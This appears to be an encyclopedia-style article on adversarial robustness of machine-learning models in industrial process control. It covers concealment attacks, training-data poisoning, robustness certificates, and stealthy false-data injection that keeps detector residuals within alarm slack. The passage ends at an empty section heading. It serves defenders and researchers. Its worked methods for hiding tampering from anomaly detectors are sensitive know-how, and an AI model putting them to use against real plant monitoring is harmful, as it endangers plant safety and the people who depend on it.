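# Adversarial robustness of machine learning in industrial process control

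## Machine learning in industrial process control and the ways it can be attacked

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately tampers with its data. It matters in industrial process control, the automatic regulation of physical processes such as water treatment, oil refining and chemical production. Plants use models trained on sensor records to detect faults, raise alarms, inspect products and sometimes adjust equipment. A wrong output can let a tank overflow or stop a production line that is working properly.

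Research on attacks against machine learning began outside industrial control. A 2025 taxonomy of these attacks by the US standards institute NIST traces the field to a 1988 work by Kearns and Li, followed by studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Most research in the following years dealt with images. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, attributed this partly to the difficulty of altering other kinds of data. An attacker can recolour any pixel and still have a valid picture, but a program or network packet may stop working if one byte is changed. In an early attempt on industrial data, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*,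 attacked a detector trained on recordings from a small water-treatment plant.

### From the sensor to the model

In a simple water tank system, a level sensor measures the height of the water and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the value with the target level, called the setpoint, and switches a pump on or off to maintain it. The sensor, controller and pump (the "actuator") form a control loop, which works without any machine learning. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

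A supervisory system, in many plants a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, sits above the PLC. It collects values from many controllers, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and displays them on screens where operators can also change setpoints. It also sends the values to the historian, the database in which a plant stores its sensor readings and events. A model takes its inputs from the historian or the live stream. Its output goes to an operator or a maintenance planner, or in some applications back to the controllers.

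Engineers number these layers using the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators are level 0, local controllers level 1, supervision of a single line level 2, site-wide systems such as the historian level 3, and business networks levels 4 and 5. The US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work in the business layers and may use data exported from the plant.

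The effect of a false level reading depends on where along this path an attacker inserts it. If the attacker changes the reading at the sensor, the PLC, the screen, the historian and the model all receive the same wrong number. Changing only the copy that feeds the model misleads the model but leaves the pump under correct control, so the attacker needs a second manipulation to make any water spill. Experiments place the attack at different points. In Zizzo and colleagues' work, the attacker falsifies the actuator readings sent to the detector, while in *IstGPT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, the attacker writes altered values into the PLC itself.

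### What the models do

A fault-diagnosis model classifies sensor data as a specific fault or as normal operation. It needs labelled examples of each fault. An anomaly detector can work without them because it models normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Many detectors predict the next reading and compute the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. If the predicted level is 702 mm, a reading of 701 mm gives a residual of −1 mm, and a reading of 650 mm gives −52 mm.

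Soft sensors are models that estimate quantities, such as the concentration of a product, that no instrument measures directly or that a laboratory measures only a few times a day. Other models analyze images. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that replaced manual inspection in the manufacture of disposable gas lighters and looks for cracks and misaligned parts. It also describes a maintenance model, trained on three years of readings from industrial presses, that could predict failures up to a month ahead. Learned controllers are models trained to choose control actions or setpoints, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

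Models for fault diagnosis, anomaly detection and maintenance prediction normally only inform a person, who decides what to do, while learned controllers act on the process directly. Soft sensors and inspection cameras can do either. A soft sensor in effect acts on the process when a controller uses its estimate as a measurement, and a camera does so when its output operates the reject gate. Some modern PLCs also run small pre-trained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with models that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Models that only advise can also cause harm, since an operator who gets no alarm may have no reason to check the process.

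### Adversarial inputs, poisoning and ordinary faults

An adversarial input is data altered at run time to make a trained model give a wrong output. Much of the literature calls this evasion. Poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly; NIST's taxonomy also counts tampering with the model's parameters as poisoning. Industrial research has concentrated on adversarial inputs, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), so there is less evidence on poisoning.

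The tank shows how both differ from a plain breakdown. Suppose water flows in steadily, raising the level by 2 mm a minute. The PLC starts the drain pump at 800 mm and stops it at 500 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,000 mm. An anomaly detector predicts each reading from the previous one, the inflow and the state of the pump. Every month the plant retrains it on the historian's records and sets the alarm threshold, currently 10 mm, from the residuals in those records.

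| | Falsified reading | Poisoned log | Ordinary sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An intruder keeps the pump off at 800 mm and sends the detector a level that falls as if the pump were running | An intruder edits last month's records so that they contain large, erratic jumps marked as normal | The sensor sticks at 650 mm |
| Effect on the detector | Residuals stay small, so no alarm sounds | Retraining widens the threshold to 40 mm | Each residual is −2 mm, well inside the threshold |
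| Effect on the tank | It overflows after 100 minutes | Nothing at first; later a leak that causes residuals of 30 mm raises no alarm | The PLC never starts the pump, and the tank overflows after 175 minutes |

The falsified reading is a concealment attack, in which someone falsifies readings to hide an ongoing physical manipulation from an anomaly detector. The stuck sensor does just as much damage to the tank, but its error isn't designed to evade the detector. It leaves the same residual, with the same sign, minute after minute, and a slightly better detector would catch it. An attacker can choose the moment, keep the level consistent with the reported state of the pump, and stay under a known threshold. Handling broken sensors and random noise is therefore a much easier test for a detector than catching an attack. Performing well on untampered data is also an easier test, and *Robustness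 of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* warns against treating such results as evidence of robustness.

### Describing an attacker

Any claim that a model is robust depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and how much the attacker can alter the data.

NIST groups attackers' goals into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy breaches. Most work on industrial systems concerns integrity, where the attacker wants a detector to raise no alarm or a fault-diagnosis model to report the wrong fault. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to report one particular wrong fault; otherwise, any wrong fault will do. An availability attack might use poisoning to make a detector raise so many false alarms that staff switch it off. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. They do not disturb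 the process directly, but the information could help someone who wants to disturb it.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. NIST treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the more practical threat, with a range of "gray-box" assumptions in between. An attacker who doesn't know the model can still train a substitute, build adversarial inputs against it and use them on the real target, often successfully. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and a defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks has not been seriously tested.

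An attacker in a plant needs to know more than the model. Zizzo and colleagues added knowledge of the computer network and of the process itself. An attacker who cannot predict how the process will respond can only choose the best false value for the next time step, and may have no plausible value left a few steps later. In their experiment, knowing how the system evolves was crucial to staying hidden. They gave their attacker perfect knowledge of both plant and detector, which they called a very strong assumption. *IstGPT* assumes an attacker who knows less, either a remote intruder on the plant network or someone on site with physical access to the devices, who understands industrial protocols in general but not the plant's detailed configuration.

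An attacker's access also includes the ability to test inputs on the target model. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can easily send that many to a cloud service, but each query to a detector in a running plant would be a false reading that might raise an alarm, so figures from cloud services probably do not apply there.

The perturbation budget is the largest change to the data an attacker is assumed able to make. Where it applies to each input value, researchers write it ε and require that

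|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i,

where xᵢ is the true value and x′ᵢ the altered one. Models usually receive rescaled readings, so ε means nothing in physical terms until one undoes the scaling. If the tank's range of 0 to 1,000 mm becomes 0 to 1, then ε = 0.05 allows an error of 50 mm. On a thermometer that covers 0 to 200 °C, the same ε allows 10 °C, which could be trivial in one process and dangerous in another.

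A budget can instead limit how many values change, however large each change is. Zizzo and colleagues argued that an attacker on a plant network always faces at least this kind of limit, since the attacker can compromise only so many channels and some data fields can't be altered without breaking the message. A defence built for an intruder who fully controls three sensors may fail against one who can slightly change every sensor's readings, and vice versa. Zizzo and colleagues also suggested asking when the attacker can strike and whether a person is watching. A falsification large enough to fool a detector may look odd on an operator's screen, though events in a power grid can happen too fast for anyone to react.

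### Why plant data differ from images

Plant readings obey physics. For a tank with cross-section A, conservation of water requires

A × (change in level) = (inflow − outflow) × (elapsed time).

An attacker who alters the reported level but not the flow or the pump's state will usually violate this equation. A larger plant has hundreds of such relations among its sensors. *SRLR* (2025), a method that recovers a PLC's control rules from plant data, uses them to detect attacks, because tampering with a sensor value disturbs its stable relationship with the corresponding actuator. Small changes are also impossible for some readings, such as those from a valve that reports only "open" or "closed".

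These constraints limit the attacker's choices, and published results that ignore them can mislead. NIST's taxonomy cites two studies of network security in which attack methods taken from continuous domains such as images produced inputs that could not occur in practice. An experiment that changes every sensor reading independently within ε may likewise overstate the danger to a real plant. But the constraints do not stop an attacker who knows them. The falsified reading in the table above, for example, satisfies the water balance on paper.

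Time makes a second difference. A misread photograph has no effect on the next photograph, but if a wrong reading keeps a pump off, the tank is fuller a minute later and every later reading starts from there. Persistence also helps the defender, because small errors add up. Zizzo and colleagues used a detector that keeps running totals of the residuals, one for errors in each direction. For readings that are too low, the total is

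Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + min(0, rₜ + μ + σ),

where rₜ is the current residual and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals on the training data. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 mm, the stuck sensor adds −1.5 mm every minute. An alarm set at −15 mm would sound after ten minutes, long before the tank overflowed. To escape this detector an attacker has to keep the accumulated error small for as long as the attack lasts, which is much harder than fooling it once.

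Processes also drift as pumps wear, filters clog and operators change the recipe. A model trained on last year's data gradually loses accuracy, so plants retrain it. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. Genuine drift can also hide slow poisoning, because staff expect gradual changes in the records.

### Safety systems that do not depend on the model

Many hazardous plants have a further layer of protection, the safety instrumented system. NIST's guide describes it as a set of sensors, logic and final control elements (such as valves or switches) that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It often runs independently of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. On the tank, it could be a separate float switch at 950 mm that closes the inlet valve. With that switch, none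 of the three cases in the table ends in an overflow, whatever the anomaly detector reports.

This protection depends on how separate the safety system is from the control system. If the float switch and the PLC shared one level sensor, a single false reading would defeat both. Some modern designs combine control and safety functions in one device or let the two communicate. The Triton malware, which Chigullapally and colleagues cite, attacked safety instrumented systems themselves. A safety system also reacts only at its thresholds, so it does not trip when a model slowly pushes a process towards waste, wear or poor product within the permitted range.

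### Four plants that researchers share

Plant owners seldom release their data, so researchers return again and again to the same few sources.

The Tennessee Eastman Process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993 as a test problem for control methods. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, with 41 measured quantities and 12 inputs that a controller can adjust. Researchers can switch on built-in faults and repeat runs, which makes the simulation suitable for work on both fault-diagnosis models and learned controllers.

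SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a test bed, a small working plant built for research, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues) describes its six stages, which filter 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute. The first stage is a tank much like the one above, with a flow sensor, a level sensor, an inlet valve and two pumps. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which, according to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page, the researchers launched 41 attacks.

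WADI (Water Distribution) is a sister test bed. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. In December 2019 SUTD removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable and added attack labels, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

BATADAL holds simulated data for C-Town, a medium-sized water distribution network. It comes from a competition that SUTD researchers organised with colleagues in Israel and Cyprus. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page describes a simulated year without attacks and about six more months with several attacks, some only approximately labelled. According to WaterFutures, a site that packages the data for Python users, the 43 columns of readings may include values that the simulated attacker has already falsified.

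SWaT and WADI provide data from real water and pumps, with real sensor noise, all of which simulations cannot fully reproduce. But a recorded plant cannot respond to an attack. When researchers alter the data to fool a detector, the valves do not move differently and no operator investigates. Zizzo and colleagues acknowledged that in their SWaT experiment, the dataset fixed when the overflow began and they could not include a human operator. A simulator such as Tennessee Eastman can respond to false data, but its physics is simplified.

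### Counting errors

Studies report their results in a handful of measures, all computed from the same counts. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 stretches of plant data, of which 50 contain an attack:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 40 | 10 |
| Normal operation | 20 | 930 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. Accuracy on data nobody has tampered with is called clean accuracy. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that raise no alarm, 20%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 73%.

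Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would still score 95% on these data. If an attacker conceals 30 of the 40 attacks that the detector had caught, accuracy falls only from 97% to 94%, but recall falls from 80% to 20% and F1 drops to 25%.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and they are far more common in test recordings than in working plants. If one stretch in 10,000 contained an attack, the detector in the table would raise more than 250 false alarms for every genuine one, assuming its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same.

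## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Testing a model shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. Adversarial training, in which engineers retrain a model on adversarial inputs with the correct labels, often improves test results but does not prove that the model will resist new attacks. A certificate is a proof that no input change within a stated limit can alter a model's output. Researchers have found such proofs for several kinds of model, and have also proved that certain detectors must miss certain attacks. Each proof depends on assumptions about the attacker and the data, and many of these assumptions do not hold in real plants.

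### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a fault if the total score passes some limit. An attacker who can change every input by at most ε gains most by raising each input that has a positive weight and lowering each input that has a negative one. The score then moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and no other change within the budget moves it further.

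Suppose a model reads 52 sensors over 32 time steps, so it has 1,664 inputs, and its mean absolute weight is 0.02. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can shift the score by 0.001 through an average input and by 0.05 × 1,664 × 0.02 = 1.66 through all of them together. That is enough to cause a false fault report if a window of normal data scores 1 unit below the limit. A model can cope well with noisy sensors and still fail against an attacker, because random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same magnitude and the direction of each error is independently random, with either direction equally likely, the typical shift is about 0.04, some forty times smaller than the attacker's.

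The formula also works as a certificate, because an attacker who stays within the budget cannot flip the verdict on a window that scores more than 1.66 from the limit. It assumes that the attacker can alter every sensor. An intruder who controls three sensors can change only 96 inputs, and the same ε then moves the score by only about 0.1. To move it by 1.66, the intruder would have to change each of those inputs by 0.87, which is most of a sensor's range if readings run from 0 to 1. Many of the input combinations that the worst case requires are also physically impossible. For a linear model, the bound is therefore safe but often pessimistic. For a neural network, it holds only approximately and only close to a given input, because the effective weights change with the operating state.

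### Interval bounds

A neural network consists of layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Interval bound propagation applies the linear bound to one layer at a time. It starts with a range for every reading, such as 690 to 710 mm for a tank level, and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take. Those ranges become the inputs to the second layer, and the process repeats through the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the reported fault is then higher than the highest possible score of every alternative, no change within the starting ranges can change which fault is reported. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes only two passes through the network.

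Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the level reading and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range of −20 to 20 mm. In a deep network, these overestimates build up until the final ranges overlap, even where the model is robust. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks but become tight if the networks are trained with them.

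That kind of training starts as ordinary training, and engineers then gradually increase both ε and the importance of the worst-case score. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reports that results depend heavily on this schedule and that finding a good one for a new dataset can take extensive experiments. A plant that retrains its model every month would at least have to check each time that the old schedule still works. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that interval methods support a limited range of network designs and need too much time and memory for complex ones.

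One advantage of interval bounds for plants is that each sensor can have its own range. An engineer can give zero width to a gauge on protected wiring and a wide range to one that an intruder could reach over the network. Giving three sensors their full range will often leave no certificate, but that result is useful because it means the proof cannot rule out that readings from those three sensors alone could determine the verdict.

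### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not look inside the network. The system adds random noise to every input, asks the model for a verdict, repeats this many times and reports the most common verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning verdict. If p is above one half, nobody can change the result without altering the input by at least

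R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is a Euclidean distance, which means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

When an attacker moves the input by some distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds, which means the winning share can only fall gradually. For a given p, the most fragile model has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Cohen and his co-authors also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p alone.

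With σ = 0.25 and p of at least 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. What this allows in a plant depends on how an attacker spreads the change over the 1,664 inputs:

| Altered readings | Number of inputs | Certified change to each | On a level gauge of 0 to 1,000 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 0.32 | 320 mm |
| One sensor for the whole window | 32 | 0.057 | 57 mm |
| Three sensors for the whole window | 96 | 0.033 | 33 mm |
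| Every sensor for the whole window | 1,664 | 0.008 | 8 mm |

The certificate thus covers a sizeable error in one instrument, but only very small errors if the attacker can alter every instrument. A change of 0.05 to every input has a Euclidean length of 2.04, more than six times the certified radius. Covering it at p = 0.9 would take noise of about 1.6, which is larger than the full range of every sensor. A higher p does not help enough. Cohen and colleagues calculated that certifying a radius of 4σ, which here is 1.0, takes about 100,000 noisy copies even if all of them are classified the same way.

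Noise of 0.25 is already severe for process data. On the level gauge it means a standard deviation of 250 mm, and averaging all 32 readings would still leave 44 mm, enough to hide a leak that has lowered the level by 30 mm. Training the model on noisy data, as Cohen and his co-authors did with photographs, helps, but their more robust models were still less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy, with 49% of images both correct and certified. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. Plant faults that cause large changes in many sensors might be easier to detect through the noise than subtle ones, but only a test on the plant's own data can show whether they are.

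Certifying one image took 15 to 110 seconds, depending on the dataset and network, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Most plant models are probably much smaller and would run faster. Classifying an input without certifying it also takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, the ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions, so operators would need a rule for when the model gives no classification.

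The basic method also treats all inputs alike. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an asymmetric variant that allows larger changes in some directions than in others, which could reflect that some sensors are easier to reach. Valves that report only "open" or "closed" need a different treatment, since adding Gaussian noise to such a value makes little sense. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) develops a certificate for inputs that mix continuous parts, such as images, with discrete parts, such as text. The same mathematics should apply to a mix of gauge readings and valve states.

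### Certified answers can be wrong

A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same. It does not show whether that answer is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the input. Certificates are easily misunderstood on this point, which Cullen and colleagues consider a security risk in itself. A model that reported normal operation regardless of the readings would receive a certificate every time. A window of data that an intruder has falsified can also receive one, in which case the certificate proves only that small further changes would not restore the right answer.

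To use a certificate, a plant needs outside grounds for believing that any tampering stays within the budget. It can then conclude that the model's classification is the same as it would have been on the true readings. Cullen et al. also warn that an attacker who sees certificates can use them to rule out regions where searching is pointless, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

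The choice of distance raises another problem. If a batch starts a few seconds late, every reading moves along the time axis, and the Euclidean distance from the usual pattern can be large although nothing important has changed. Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that first stretches or compresses the time axis to find the best match between two recordings. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, presented what they describe as the first certificate for anomaly detectors under this distance. They smooth the detector's anomaly score with random noise, obtain a Euclidean radius r, and convert it into a DTW radius

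e = √(M² + r² − V²) − M if r is greater than V, and e = 0 otherwise.

V measures how much the readings vary over neighbouring time steps, combined over all sensors and the whole window, and M is the largest such variation at a single step. The condition matters for plants because V grows with the number of sensors. If each of the 1,664 inputs varies by 1% of its range within a few steps, V is about 0.41. This exceeds the radius of 0.32 calculated above, so the certificate no longer guarantees any robustness.

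The experiments are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues tried three detectors on public datasets and attributed the weaker results on two of the datasets to many channels and greater variance. On one of these two, a detector had certificates for only 11% of test inputs. On a water dataset, all three detectors had certificates for more than 95% of inputs, but the effect on accuracy varied. One kept its F1 of 0.51, while the best fell from 0.78 to 0.55. On credit card data, a third detector had certificates for 99.9% of inputs but an F1 of 0.003, so its output was provably stable but it was useless as a detector. Liu and colleagues also attacked one detector with a budget beyond the certified radius. On the water data, its F1 was 0.24 without a defence, 0.42 with ordinary smoothing and 0.53 with the new method. This test result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover attacks of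 that size.

*Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to a classifier that identifies gases from laser measurements, which is among the closest that certificates have come to industrial instruments. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports measured robustness up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy on computer networks. This suggests that the certificates understated robustness, but the comparison favours the measured figure. It excluded inputs that the model misclassified even without an attack, and the attacks came from a substitute model, so a stronger attacker might have narrowed the gap.

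Most certificates concern classifiers, and Cullen and colleagues describe work on regression and reinforcement learning as only beginning. Learned controllers are harder to certify because their outputs feed back into the process. A certificate might show that a falsified temperature can change a valve command by at most 2%, but that change slightly alters the state of the process, the controller responds to the new state, and the differences may shrink or grow over the next thousand steps. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the controller and the process together, and its reliability depends on how accurately the equations describe the process. Separate software can limit the controller's actions, which avoids the need to prove anything about the network itself.

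### Voting against poisoned records

Run-time certificates do not cover attacks on the training process. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a certificate against an attacker who inserts or deletes training records. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k separate groups based on the record's content. Engineers train one model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. Inserting or deleting a record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

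Suppose 50 models classify a window of readings, 38 as normal operation and 12 as a valve fault. An attacker who corrupts one of the 38 can at most switch its vote, which cuts the lead of 26 by two. After 12 corrupted models the count is 26 to 24, and a thirteenth would produce a tie. The verdict is therefore safe against any 12 insertions or deletions. Editing an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new content may send it to a different group, so the verdict is safe against any six edits.

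In tests on images of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted records. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, it certified at least half against only nine. Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, which is enough for easy tasks, but on harder ones the models become inaccurate and disagree, leaving thin majorities. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by reusing each record in several models in a structured way. Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both schemes come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that the underlying models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. That argument rests on an unproved conjecture.

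Counting individual records does not suit data from a plant historian. A plant that stores one record every 5 seconds produces 720 an hour, so an intruder who edits an hour of data would reach all 50 groups several times over. Overlapping windows of 32 time steps make this worse, because a single false reading appears in 32 training examples. Dividing the data by time would help. If each of the 50 models learns from a different week, an intruder with three weeks of continuous access can corrupt at most four of them, well within the 12 that the vote tolerates. But a model trained on a week without a valve fault can't recognise one, and models trained on old weeks describe a plant that has since changed.

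Shared data preparation steps can also void the proof without anyone noticing. If engineers rescale all readings by the highest value in the entire log, one extreme false value alters the training data of all 50 models. The vote also does not protect against everything that happens after training. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it covers backdoors, patterns that trigger a wrong output at run time, only if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make them work.

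### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

Long before the work on certificates, engineers who study control and power systems had asked what a detector can learn from residuals at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave a discouraging answer for linear systems. A grid operator cannot measure every quantity of interest directly, so software estimates them from many meters. The model is

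z = Hx + e,

where z holds the meter readings, x the unknown state of the grid, e the measurement errors, and H describes how the state determines the readings. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

Now let an attacker add Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state. Because the estimator is linear, the estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residual is

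(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. No alarm threshold helps, however low, because the falsified readings are just as consistent as the true ones. They describe a different but perfectly possible state.

For example, where two pipes in a process plant join into one, the three meters might read 40, 60 and 100 litres a minute. An intruder who changes only the first reading, to 45, breaks the balance. Also changing the second to 55 restores it, so an intruder who controls both meters can hide an error of any size. One defence is to protect two of the three meters, because any change to the remaining one then leaves a residual.

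In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that tampering with 10 was enough in most cases for a hidden attack to set one chosen state variable to a false value. They also noted that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and outages, and must get access to meters that are often behind locked doors. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong.

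The proof assumes a linear system, but chemical reactors have delays and nonlinear reactions, so they are only approximately linear, and only near a fixed operating point. An attack of the form Hc on a reactor therefore leaves some residual. This gives limited protection, because any working threshold has to tolerate ordinary measurement error, and the same research showed how an attacker can exploit that tolerance to do further damage. A plant's pipe layout also changes less often than the switch settings in a power grid, so stolen knowledge of it probably stays useful for longer.

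### Errors that build up slowly

Adding up residuals over time should expose an attacker who hides inside the tolerance. The tank's running total caught the stuck sensor in this way, because the sensor's error exceeded the small allowance, or slack, that the alarm subtracts at each step. But an attacker who knows the slack can stay within it. In 2016 Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, analysed the common form of this alarm, known as CUSUM (cumulative sum):

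Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b),

where rₖ is the residual at step k and b is the slack. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. They showed that an attacker can keep every false reading exactly b away from the prediction for as long as desired.

Suppose readings arrive every second, the slack is 0.5 mm, and the detector predicts each level from the last reported level plus the net inflow. An intruder reports a level 0.5 mm below the prediction. The residual is 0.5 mm, the slack cancels it, and S stays at zero. The next prediction starts from the false reading, so the intruder can subtract another 0.5 mm each second. After 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, the reported level is 1 m too low and S is still zero. In practice, a much smaller error could cause an overflow. The tank that Urbina and his colleagues studied overflows 0.3 m above its high-level mark, and an error of that size takes ten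 minutes to build up at this rate.

The flaw is the starting point of each prediction. If the detector instead starts from a trusted level and adds up the measured flows, the residual grows to 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 mm and so on, and an alarm set at 15 mm sounds after nine seconds. But ordinary flow meter errors accumulate in the same way, so the detector has to return to a real level reading from time to time. That reading should preferably come from a second gauge on separate wiring, because each return to a gauge the intruder controls resets the residual and lets the intruder begin again.

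Detection rates can't be used to compare defences against such an attacker, because a hidden attack has a detection rate of zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues proposed plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. On this measure, alarms based on accumulated residuals did better than alarms based on individual readings. More accurate models of the process also helped, but in an experiment on water acidity they only slowed the attacker, who needed more than five minutes to drive the pH below 5 against the best model and less than three against the others.

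### Setting alarm thresholds against the worst hidden attack

Even if some hidden attacks are unavoidable, a plant can try to limit the damage they do. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) treats this as an optimisation problem. Its detector predicts each critical sensor's reading from the other sensors and the control signals, and raises an alarm if any residual exceeds that sensor's threshold. The attacker knows the whole system, can falsify up to B sensors, and wants to make one critical reading as low (or as high) as possible without setting off an alarm. A falsely low pressure reading, for example, could lead the controller to raise the real pressure. Falsifying one sensor also changes the predictions for others, so the attacker has to keep every residual within its threshold.

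Finding the worst attack is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. For linear predictors, the problem can be written as a mixed-integer linear programme, which existing software can handle. For neural networks, one method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current readings, takes a small step, checks the result against the real network and repeats. This finds a good attack but not necessarily the worst one, so the computed damage is a lower bound on the damage the worst attack could do.

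The defender chooses the thresholds first, and the attacker responds with the best hidden attack against them. The algorithm lowers the threshold of the sensor where that attack does the most damage and raises the threshold where it does the least, so that the total number of false alarms hardly changes. It then computes the new best attack and repeats the adjustment until it finds no further improvement.

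A test of this on the Tennessee Eastman simulation used five critical sensors that measure pressure, temperature and levels. An attack on the sensors could drive the reactor's pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kPa within about two hours. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear models, but they usually let hidden attacks falsify the readings further, often by a wide margin. An average of the two kinds of model also tended to be more vulnerable than the linear model alone. A plant that picks its detector by prediction error could end up with the weaker defence. Tuning the thresholds, which was tried only on the linear models, substantially reduced the worst damage without adding false alarms.

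Unlike a certificate, the procedure guarantees nothing about its final thresholds, because the search may stop at a local optimum. The simulation also assumes that the plant keeps behaving as it did in the training data. Wear and new recipes change the residuals, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation after every retraining. The algorithm tightened the alarm on the stripping column's level and relaxed the one on the reactor's temperature, where hidden attacks did the least damage. The relaxed alarm responds later to ordinary faults in the temperature sensor, which are far more common than attacks, and the total number of false alarms does not reflect this delay.

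## Fault-diagnosis models attacked and defended on a simulated chemical plant

Certificates guarantee little when an attacker can alter every input of a large model, so engineers mostly have to test a defence by attacking the model and counting its errors. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, using data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They attacked three neural networks in six ways, first without protection, then with each of five defences, and finally with two defences combined.

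### Three networks and 28 faults

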